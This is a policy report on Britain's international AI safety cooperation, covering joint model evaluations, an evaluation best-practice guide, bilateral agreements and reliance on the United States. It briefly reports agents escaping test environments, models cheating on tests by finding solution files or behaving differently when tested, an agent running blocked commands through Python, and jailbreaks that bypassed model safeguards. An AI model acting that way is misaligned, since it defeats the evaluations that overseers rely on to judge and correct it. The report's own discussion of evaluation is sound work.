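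The larger model, whose weights are not public, passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, the best results for conversation were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but Seah and colleagues reasonably take the gap as a sign that safe behaviour is harder for agents. Agents are also harder to judge, with the two judge models disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

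Some passes may also reflect poor ability rather than good safeguards, and a single pass rate does not separate the two. Both models handled hidden instructions more safely in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that they weren't competent enough in Farsi to carry the instructions out. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. Even the larger model's baseline pass rate in English differs within the report, from 57 per cent in the Canadian team's section to 60 per cent in the French team's.

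The hacking strand came closest to a controlled experiment on why scores differ. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They allowed ten attempts per task and set a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With the standard prompt, the two models solved about 68 and 57 per cent of Intercode but only 11 and 8 per cent of Cybench. Neither adding instructions to reason carefully nor removing one of the agents' tools made a significant difference. An agent that lost its tool for typing system commands could often run the same commands from inside a Python program. Doubling the token budget had almost no effect. The prompt seemed to matter a great deal in the first exercise,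 but the teams had taken quite different approaches to prompting. In this exercise, they made small changes to a shared prompt.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, hurt one model's performance. The report identifies that model as Model E in its results but as Model F in its recommendations, so a reader who used only the recommendations would adjust the wrong model.

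A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts an evaluator allows and how it counts them. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If an agent solves a task on three attempts out of ten, its average success rate is 30 per cent, but it gets full marks on pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. Pass@10 is the better guide to what a patient hacker could do with the model, while the average is more useful to a company that needs the job done the first time. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten gave little extra precision.

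Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which ruined four attempts out of ten. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Many of those tasks were still solvable, but the scores probably understate what the agents could do.

The third exercise showed that agents often struggle to recognise sensitive information. Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), have since followed this up by themselves, testing whether agents leak data during routine work when nobody is attacking them.

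### What the network recommends

By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight general principles. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. The members could not yet agree on some harder matters, including how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model.

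The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first best-practice guide. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, which test models for governments and businesses. Much of its advice applies to problems that had come up in the exercises.

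The guide's rule on comparability would have helped the three teams in 2024. Under this rule, evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they can vary the prompts to suit the purpose of the test. They should hold the prompt constant to learn whether it suits one model better than another, and tailor it to each model to find the most that model can do.

That risks tuning the prompt until it fits the test. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use three to explore how the model behaves and about 75 to try out prompts and settings. The evaluator would keep the other 22 or so unseen until the final run and report only the score on those. The network says that failing to keep the groups separate is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

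Evaluators who use a judge model should check a sample of its grades against human grades. They should also run each question several times and keep full records of what the model and the judge wrote. These records help evaluators catch models that cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions it.

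These are sensible recommendations, but the network took 20 months to agree on them, and they cover only the simplest kind of test, those that already exist and are graded automatically. The guide leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and how to interpret results, which are the areas governments worry about most. The network refers readers to outside guidance on several of these areas and plans to focus on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

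The guide also builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. So the United States has shaped the network's common method even though it did not take part in the largest joint test.

Three members published their own papers around the time of the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI products rather than the model alone. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first ask which decision the result could change.

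### Paying for research together

A test can show that a model misbehaves but not how to fix it. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on that problem. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work.

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million. Canada's AI Safety Institute was the first foreign government partner, and Australia's institute joined later. Other backers include charitable funders and some of the companies whose models the institutes test, among them Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI announced the first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. Researchers can receive grants of up to £1 million, and some also get computing power.

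The fund suits middle powers because Canada and Australia can support a larger programme than they might set up alone, and much of the research needs no access to unreleased models. But £27 million is tiny compared with what the companies spend on making AI more capable, and their contributions to the fund create an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI alone gave about a fifth of the money. The conflict would matter less if governments paid a larger share.

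### Does measurement have to come before rules?

The network has no authority, and its members depend on companies for access to models that are not open-weight. Every model the network has named in its joint exercises is open-weight, so the institutes could download and test it without asking anyone. These were not the models that worried governments most, and none of the three published reports describes a joint test of a frontier model before its release. AISI has access to unreleased frontier models through its own voluntary arrangements with developers, but membership of the network does not give Kenya or South Korea the same access.

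More access would not be enough on its own. By September 2026 leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined the problem of making the results useful. The network can reasonably claim to be working on that problem.

Its defenders can argue that countries need comparable measurements before they can have common rules. This is clearly right for some rules. A treaty might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92 per cent on some dangerous skill. If the first GSM8K results had been for that skill, Llama would have needed the safeguards under the American and British institutes' results but not under Singapore's. A developer could choose the institute whose results suited it, and governments would argue about token limits instead of safety.

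However, many useful rules do not depend on a test score. A government can require companies to report serious incidents or let inspectors in without settling how many attempts an agent should get in a test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the network's guide notes. The guide may help companies and regulators work out what that means in practice. This is probably the network's most realistic way to influence regulation, since the EU's AI Office is both a member and a regulator.

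So the case for measuring first is weaker than the case for measuring at the same time. It also depends on the network keeping up with the technology, which the network has not done so far. Agents from several companies were breaking out of their test environments in the same summer that the network finished its guide to question-and-answer tests. A more convincing exercise would have several members run the same agent tests on a new frontier model before its release, with the developer's consent, and publish how much their scores differed.

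## What do the UK's agreements with other countries contain?

Alongside the network's joint tests, the UK has made AI agreements with individual governments. Most commit officials to share information and methods, but very few specify a sum of money, a deadline or a piece of work that an outsider could check. Canada is the best case to examine closely because the two governments have revisited their partnership several times since 2024, so their later promises can be compared with the earlier ones.

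### What Britain and Canada first promised

The UK's partnership with Canada began in January 2024, when the two governments signed a memorandum on helping researchers and companies get secure, affordable access to computing power. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), they agreed to explore ways to do this, look for joint research projects in fields such as biomedicine, and share information about training. The memorandum has "no financial obligations" and no legal force, and it left officials to settle the resources and timing later.

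The British and Canadian ministers responsible for technology, Michelle Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, used more definite language that May in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). They said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges and secondments, in which an employee of one institute works temporarily at the other. AISI would also share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers in Britain, when the two institutes did research together. With the American institute, they planned a research programme on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI as well as the models themselves.

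Canada had not yet opened its institute, so some vagueness was unavoidable. The ministers said they would work out the details later and move towards a memorandum of understanding on AI safety.

Thirteen months later that memorandum still seemed to be pending. Keir Starmer and Mark Carney met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025 and announced a Growth and Innovation Partnership that covered AI and seven other subjects. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) promises "a partnership agreement" between the two institutes. It is unclear whether the institutes ever signed a separate agreement. When the governments renewed the partnership in 2026, they traced it to the announcements of 2024 and 2025 and mentioned no other text.

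Starmer and Carney named no sum or date for AI safety, but they were more specific about other things. They put $14.8 million into research on making medicines and $5.7 million into a fund for civil society groups at risk of digital attack. They also gave a new working group on trade six months to report back, and its tasks included exploring cooperation on sovereign AI infrastructure.

They also announced two memoranda with Cohere, Canada's leading developer of language models. Under the Canadian one, Cohere would work with Canada's institute and develop its plans for data centres in the country. Under the British one, it would expand in the UK. Both governments therefore wanted Cohere as an investor and a supplier, while Canada's institute was to work with it on safety. A government that wants a company's investment and services has a reason to be lenient with it, though the arrangement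 is not necessarily improper.

Six weeks later, on 30 July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that it would help to pay for AISI's Alignment Project, the safety research fund described in the previous section. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* gives the amount. If those are Canadian dollars, the pledge was worth a little over £500,000, or under 4 per cent of the £15 million the fund started with. It is still the clearest result of the partnership, since the fund exists and researchers have received grants from it. But the governments had not mentioned the fund in either earlier announcement. The pledge probably came about because people at the two institutes knew one another and had a project ready, which is a point in favour of such partnerships even when the agreements are weakly worded.

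More agreements followed in December 2025. Under one, experts would exchange ideas on how to build and run supercomputers, according to the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* (2025). On safety, the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) records only that the institutes would continue to collaborate.

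### The renewal of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canadian governments announced a "renewed AI security partnership". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) divides it into three parts.

The part on security standards commits the two countries to work on "interoperable" standards, so that each can recognise security practices that the other accepts. For example, a developer that has shown a Canadian auditor that thieves could not easily copy its model might not have to prove this again to a British customer. The governments will also pick priorities for common international standards.

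The countries promise to "enhance" their existing information-sharing arrangements and to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. They will also compare what they have learned about making their societies and economies more resilient.

On technical cooperation, they will set up regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks are emerging and how best to test for them, but will only explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

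| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff exchanges | Governments will put measures in place | Governments will explore them |
| Compute | AISI will share its priority access for joint research | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Governments will create ways to share expertise | Regular exchanges on methods; coordinated tests to explore |
| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Five Eyes channels, where appropriate |
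| Standards | Regular exchange of information | Joint work on interoperable standards |
| Work with the US institute | Joint research on systemic AI safety | Not mentioned |

The governments promised less on staff exchanges in 2026 than in 2024. Perhaps the secondments never happened, or some did and the institutes now want a different scheme. The governments did not report how many people had moved, so it is impossible to tell from the renewal. They also did not report how much computing time Canadian researchers had used or what the institutes had found together.

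The cautious wording on coordinated tests is also surprising, since both institutes had already taken part in the network's joint exercises. The most likely explanation is that they now have newer or unreleased models in mind. AISI gets those through voluntary arrangements with developers, so it would presumably need a company's consent before involving the Canadian institute.

Even the firmer promises would be difficult to break. The governments did not say how often "regular" exchanges would take place, so one video call a year might be enough. The Five Eyes commitment looks like the most useful addition, because AISI's most worrying findings are the riskiest to publish. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders would not see those findings. A promise to have two Canadian evaluators working at AISI by next summer would be much more modest, but anyone could find out whether the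 governments had kept it.

### Agreements with other partners

The table compares the UK's main arrangements with eight other partners, and adds Norway as the most recent. "None stated" means the governments gave no figure or specific product when they announced the agreement. "None found" means there is no known public record of one. A missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened, since officials can exchange a lot without announcing it. The agreement with Australia was also only six months old in early December 2026, and the one with Norway three weeks old.

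| Partner | Date and instrument | AI safety content | Money for AI safety | Named deliverable | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | November 2024, memorandum of cooperation | Research, standards, information-sharing, testing | None stated | Joint frameworks for safety testing | None found outside the network's exercises |
| Japan | December 2022, digital partnership | AI is one subject, beside cyber security and data | None found | None found | None found |
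| South Korea | November 2023, digital partnership | AI is one subject of several | None found | None found | None found |
| Germany | First half or July of 2026, joint statement | Evaluation practice, research priorities, exchange of expertise | None stated | None stated | None found |
| France | February 2024, research partnership; 2025, "Entente Technologique" | Links between AISI and Inria, a French research institute | None found | None found | None found |
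| India | July 2024, Technology Security Initiative | AI is one of seven technologies | None found | None found | None found |
| Australia | May 2026, memorandum of understanding | Frontier capabilities, evaluation practice, research findings | None stated | None stated; staff exchanges possible | None found |
| EU | No agreement specific to AI | Dialogue between AISI and the EU's AI Office | None found | None found | Shared work in the network and on standards |
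| Norway | November 2026, statement of intent | Testing practice, knowledge of capabilities and risks | None stated | None stated | None found |

Singapore's memorandum is the most detailed of the group on safety. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, describes plans for testing frameworks that cover a model from development to use. It also mentions frameworks for sharing information and for intellectual property. These matter in practice because two institutes that write test software together need to know who owns it and who may see the results. The British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama model together that autumn, but the memorandum cannot have caused the test, which began in October, before ministers signed the memorandum on 6 November.

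Germany was a less experienced partner. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the governments name a German AI Safety and Security Institute as AISI's counterpart. But Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* describes Germany as still planning such an institute. The promise to "support mutual development" may therefore mean, for now, that AISI helps Germany set one up. That would be a more concrete benefit than most of these agreements offer, and it would give AISI a second well-funded partner in Europe.

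Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said the cooperation reflects Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that EU law gives to the AI Office. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models across the EU, so Germany can exchange research and methods with the UK but cannot speak for the office. Wildberger also said the agreement leaves both countries free to work with others.

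Safety is a smaller part of some of the newer agreements. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers "committed to explore" six areas, which include testing but also developing military AI together, hosting public computing work securely and trying out new chips from either country. Norway's clean energy is attractive to the UK, which wants more data centres. The ministers wrote that the statement creates no rights or obligations and that any cooperation depends on available resources. The business department coordinates the agreement for the UK, although AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

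The partnership with Ukraine is even more military. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, the two leaders say they are united in their resolve "to shape the transformation of modern warfare". Ukraine has battlefield experience with AI that Britain cannot get elsewhere, so in this case each side clearly has something to trade.

### Why there is no AI agreement with the EU

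The EU is the partner with the most power over AI companies, and the UK's arrangements with it are among the loosest. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes them as mainly dialogue, information exchange, updates on new rules and joint work in international bodies. The UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office cooperate on how to measure advanced models. British and European experts also write technical standards together in CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies that the UK stayed in after leaving the EU. The UK takes part in the EU's research programme and in its "AI factories" scheme, which gives researchers and companies access to supercomputers. The University of Edinburgh is due to host a British outpost of the scheme.

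The UK and the EU held a second summit on 20 November 2026, but it did not fill the gap. They concluded three agreements, covering food standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme (House of Commons Library, *UK–EU summit agreements 2026*, 2026).

The UK and the EU can cooperate on enforcing online safety laws in ways they cannot yet do for AI. In May 2024 the European Commission signed an arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to help enforce their separate laws on internet platforms. The two planned joint training, meetings of experts and shared studies on subjects such as protecting children. They could do this because each side had a law and a regulator to enforce it. The UK has no frontier AI law, and AISI cannot give orders to a developer, so the EU's AI Office has no British counterpart with matching powers. It can compare test methods with AISI but cannot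 plan a joint investigation with it. Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

### Why governments sign agreements in pairs

Agreements between two countries are attractive partly because they can be signed quickly. Narayan signed the Australian memorandum during a visit to Canberra and the Norwegian statement around a conference. Two ministers can sign in an afternoon once their officials have agreed a text, while a group of ten has to agree wording that suits every member.

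Secrecy probably matters more. Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into the control systems of a common type of water pump. Publishing the details would help attackers. Telling the whole network would mean trusting nine other members, which may have very different rules for handling secrets. Canada and Australia already receive British intelligence through Five Eyes, so AISI can warn them quickly through a system that all three countries trust. The UK has other secure links with Germany, France, Japan and Singapore, which are outside Five Eyes, but its agreements with Germany and Singapore mention no such channel for AI. The UK can therefore have much the same agreement with two countries but share far more with one of them.

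A bilateral agreement also lets a government ask for what it lacks. Britain wants energy and computing sites from Norway and combat experience from Ukraine, while many of its partners want AISI's expertise. AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos model attracted interest from other countries, Kendall said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). An institute in Canberra or Berlin can learn in a few weeks at AISI what might take it a year to work out alone.

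The arrangement also suits Britain. If each partner deals separately with Britain, AISI learns more than any of them and becomes difficult to replace. This fits Kendall's aim of making Britain indispensable. The arrangement is less obviously good for the partners, who would learn more if they also dealt with one another.

### Duplication and thin follow-up

In November 2024, two weeks after signing with the UK, Singapore made an arrangement on AI safety with the EU, which MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) describes. The network to which all three belong first met that same month, giving them two bilateral agreements and a common forum on largely the same subject.

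France and Germany announced their own partnership on AI safety and development on 17 July 2026 (MLex, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced*, 2026). The Canada-EU Digital Partnership Council first met on 8 December 2025 (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, co-chaired the meeting. The British agreements with Canada came at the end of the same week.

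Ten members can form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If every pair in the network had its own agreement and met twice a year, there would be 90 meetings a year, with each member attending 18. A large institute could manage this, but a small one would lose a noticeable part of its staff time, and the same few experts would give the same presentation repeatedly.

Some of this overlap is useful. The United States did not take part in the network's largest joint test, and the network could stall because it depends on every member's goodwill. Bilateral agreements would then let countries keep sharing information. Overlap also takes little effort when an agreement only puts two groups of specialists in touch. It does harm when governments treat a new agreement as progress and nobody has time to carry out the previous one.

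Follow-up on the agreements seems thin, because ministers get publicity for signing them and very little for reporting on them two years later. The UK's work with Canada is the best documented, but even there the public record consists mostly of further promises. The governments could publish a one-page annual list of staff exchanged, tests run and papers published at almost no cost, giving only totals for any secret work. They already accepted a reporting deadline for trade in 2025, so they could accept one for AI safety.

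### Where lower-income countries fit

The UK's agreements that focus mainly on AI safety are with rich countries, including the United States, Canada, Singapore, Germany and Australia. Its agreement with Norway, also a rich country, covers defence and compute as well as safety. Of its agreements with less wealthy countries, Ukraine's centres on war and India's covers AI as one of seven technologies. Kenya is the only lower-income member of the network.

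The UK works with poorer countries mainly through aid. It launched its AI for Development programme at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, as part of an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation, the United States and African partners. The UK's main partner in running the programme is Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries. The work began in Africa, where its aims included research laboratories at universities, AI tools that work in African languages, and help for governments that want to write their own AI rules.

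We found no published evaluation of the programme's overall results. Its funding is also less secure than it looked in 2023. The United States dismantled its aid agency in 2025, and Starmer's government decided that year to cut British aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. The programme's projects, such as helping a university in Nairobi build a language model, have to compete with vaccines and famine relief for a shrinking budget.

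One criticism is that safety cooperation mostly serves rich states, which choose both the partners and the dangers to study. AISI and its closest counterparts concentrate on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A health ministry in a poorer country may worry more about a chatbot giving bad medical advice in the local language, or about being unable to afford a reliable model. Governments scarcely mention such problems in their bilateral agreements.

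The usual reply is that poorer countries benefit from safety work wherever it takes place. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals is at least as dangerous to a country with few security specialists as to one with many, and when AISI persuades a developer to fix a fault, it is fixed for users everywhere. Institutes also publish much of their research. The network's first exercise, for instance, exposed model weaknesses in Yoruba and Swahili that developers in California might overlook.

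This reply is convincing about dangers that spread across borders, but it does not answer the complaint about who sets the priorities. A free guide to evaluation also doesn't help much if a government has no evaluators and no computers to run the tests on. The UK's May 2024 partnership with Canada contained a better answer. AISI offered to share its supercomputer access with a new institute abroad. The UK could make Kenya the same offer, add a few paid secondments, and let the Kenyan researchers choose what to test. That would cost far less than another large aid programme and give Kenya some say in what the network studies next.

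## How far does reliance on the United States limit the UK's choices?

The United States is the UK's most important partner on AI and the hardest for it to influence. American companies have let AISI examine some of their most capable models while most other governments had to wait. But in June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign users, including British ones, and the UK's requests for an exemption do not seem to have helped. British ministers have kept a tax and online safety rules that the US government dislikes, but they have been more cautious about laws aimed at AI developers.

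### The official ties

In April 2024, the British and American AI institutes agreed to work together. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, expected the partnership to produce more robust evaluations and more rigorous guidance, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

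The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 was much broader, covering nuclear energy and quantum technology as well as AI. On AI, the two governments planned joint research, shared standards and more exports of models and data centres. They also agreed to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought this wording could shape British regulation for years. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

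ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* explains that the deal depended on "substantive progress" in a separate trade agreement from May 2025, so a dispute over food could delay cooperation on AI. In December 2025, British officials confirmed that the United States had paused the deal. Britain's food safety restrictions, digital services tax and online safety rules had frustrated the Americans, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but on 27 October Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, still described the revival as partial. The two sides had not settled their disputes over the tax or online safety, and companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges.

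Military cooperation has continued despite these disputes. On 22 September 2026, the day he first met Trump as prime minister, Burnham announced an "AI and Autonomy partnership". The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on systems that both countries' forces can use together, including to protect sea lanes and air space. However, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes only the "launch of work" on a partnership. *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham gave no further detail in his UN speech that evening.

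*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could disable or withhold technology that British forces rely on. Cole and Wilkinson expect this reliance to continue. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more hopeful that Britain can develop its own military AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. Burnham's August agreement with Ukraine reduces Britain's reliance on the United States a little, because it lets Britain train military AI on non-American battlefield data.

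Intelligence ties are older and probably sturdier. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their advice, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), was mostly familiar: install security updates faster, limit access to systems, deal with unsupported software, and rehearse for a breach. They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, although ten days earlier the US government had barred its allies' cyber defenders from using two of the most capable models available.

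### The memoranda with AI companies

The UK has also signed memoranda of understanding with three leading developers: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The companies offer technology, engineers and information about their models. In return, AISI helps them find weaknesses, and they get a better chance of selling to the public sector, although the memoranda themselves are not contracts.

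Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. OpenAI agreed to do the same with its own models, to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with AISI.

Google DeepMind's memorandum with the UK government lasts 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. British researchers get priority access to systems such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The company may also lend engineers to the government and develop a version of its Gemini model that follows the national curriculum. It also promised to support the "goals and implementation" of the Technology Prosperity Deal, according to the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United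 States paused the deal that same month.

The memoranda can benefit British scientists, for example through priority access to a good weather model, but they offer little protection against losing access to frontier models. They are voluntary, and a company cannot use one to override an order from its own government. Even London-based DeepMind has had an American owner since Google bought it in 2014.

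### Who got to examine Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first, and decided not to release the model to the public. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes who had access by early June.

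| Group | Access to Mythos Preview by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| US government and its agencies | Yes |
| 12 Glasswing partners, mostly US technology companies and banks | Yes, to secure critical systems |
| More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name | Yes, to secure critical systems |
| UK's AISI | Yes; it published an evaluation in April |
| European Union | Offered access after talks |
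| Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system | Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief it |
| Most other governments and central banks | No |

AISI first gave Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

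These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves many steps across several machines, so AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

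The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

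These results went out of date within weeks. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which means growing nearly threefold in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos*, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

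Other middle powers could learn from AISI's published evaluation how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models and what the tests left out. But a government without access to the model could not repeat the tests, test its safeguards in the country's own language or use it to look for vulnerabilities in hospital software. It had to rely on Britain's results and on whatever Anthropic chose to disclose.

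### The order of June 2026

Chatham House warned on 3 June that aligning with a superpower would not guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched that week.

The Trump administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain the models. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration believed users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop them using Fable to find software flaws for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process.

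AISI's safety research may have unintentionally contributed to the order that shut Britain out. SiliconANGLE linked the order to a statement a few days earlier by the head of AISI's red team, the staff who try to break a model's safeguards. The team had reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. The link is far from certain, since Anthropic described the jailbreak that worried Washington as narrow and not universal.

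The UK and the EU both lobbied for exemptions. Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that reports at the time suggested Washington would not grant Britain's request. President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside that month's G7 summit, but the decision was the US government's. Legion, a legal AI company, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access.

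Fortune (2026) reported that the US government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". After the government lifted the order, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations, according to SC Media UK. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The US government had meanwhile issued an executive order on 2 June asking developers to let federal agencies review certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, like AISI's, but developers have more reason to cooperate with the US government because it can stop their exports.

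In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing. The EU's cyber agency did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the report "just the start" and said that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and AISI depends on early access to American models.

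McBride may be overstating the case, since AISI was evaluating the newest models by October. But the US government seems to have helped arrange those tests. If AISI now needs the government's approval as well as a company's, its access is less secure than it was in April.

### Disputes over tax and online safety

The digital services tax is the longest-running of the current disputes. Since 2020 Britain has taken 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users, and it raises around £800 million a year. The US government considers it discriminatory because many of the companies that pay it are American.

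On 23 April 2026, Trump threatened Britain with high tariffs over its digital services tax (Pietsch, 2026, *Trump Threatens High Tariffs on UK Over Digital Services Tax*). In late June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country with such a tax. In August his administration insisted that this was "not a bluff", and Burnham's government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Britain's offer seems to have been limited. Kirkwood cites a report that it would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, which could take years. The tax was still in place at the end of October.

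Britain has been firmer on online safety. The Online Safety Act makes technology companies protect users from harmful content, and in June 2026 Starmer's government banned under-16s from social media. Chatham House describes the ban as stricter than Australia's. The US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms.

### Is closeness to Washington worth the price?

Supporters of a close relationship argue that it gives Britain access that other middle powers lack. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, said that Britain, being outside the EU, could regulate technology companies in a "friendly way" and was therefore a natural long-term partner for the United States (*UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

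AISI's access to Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this view, but friendly relations between the two governments cannot fully explain it. AISI tested the model in April 2026, when Washington had not fully revived the technology deal and Trump was threatening tariffs. AISI's expertise probably mattered more, because Anthropic could expect it to run tests that few other public bodies could. The EU, which regulates American technology companies much more heavily, was also offered access within two months, so Britain's advantage was partly that it got access earlier.

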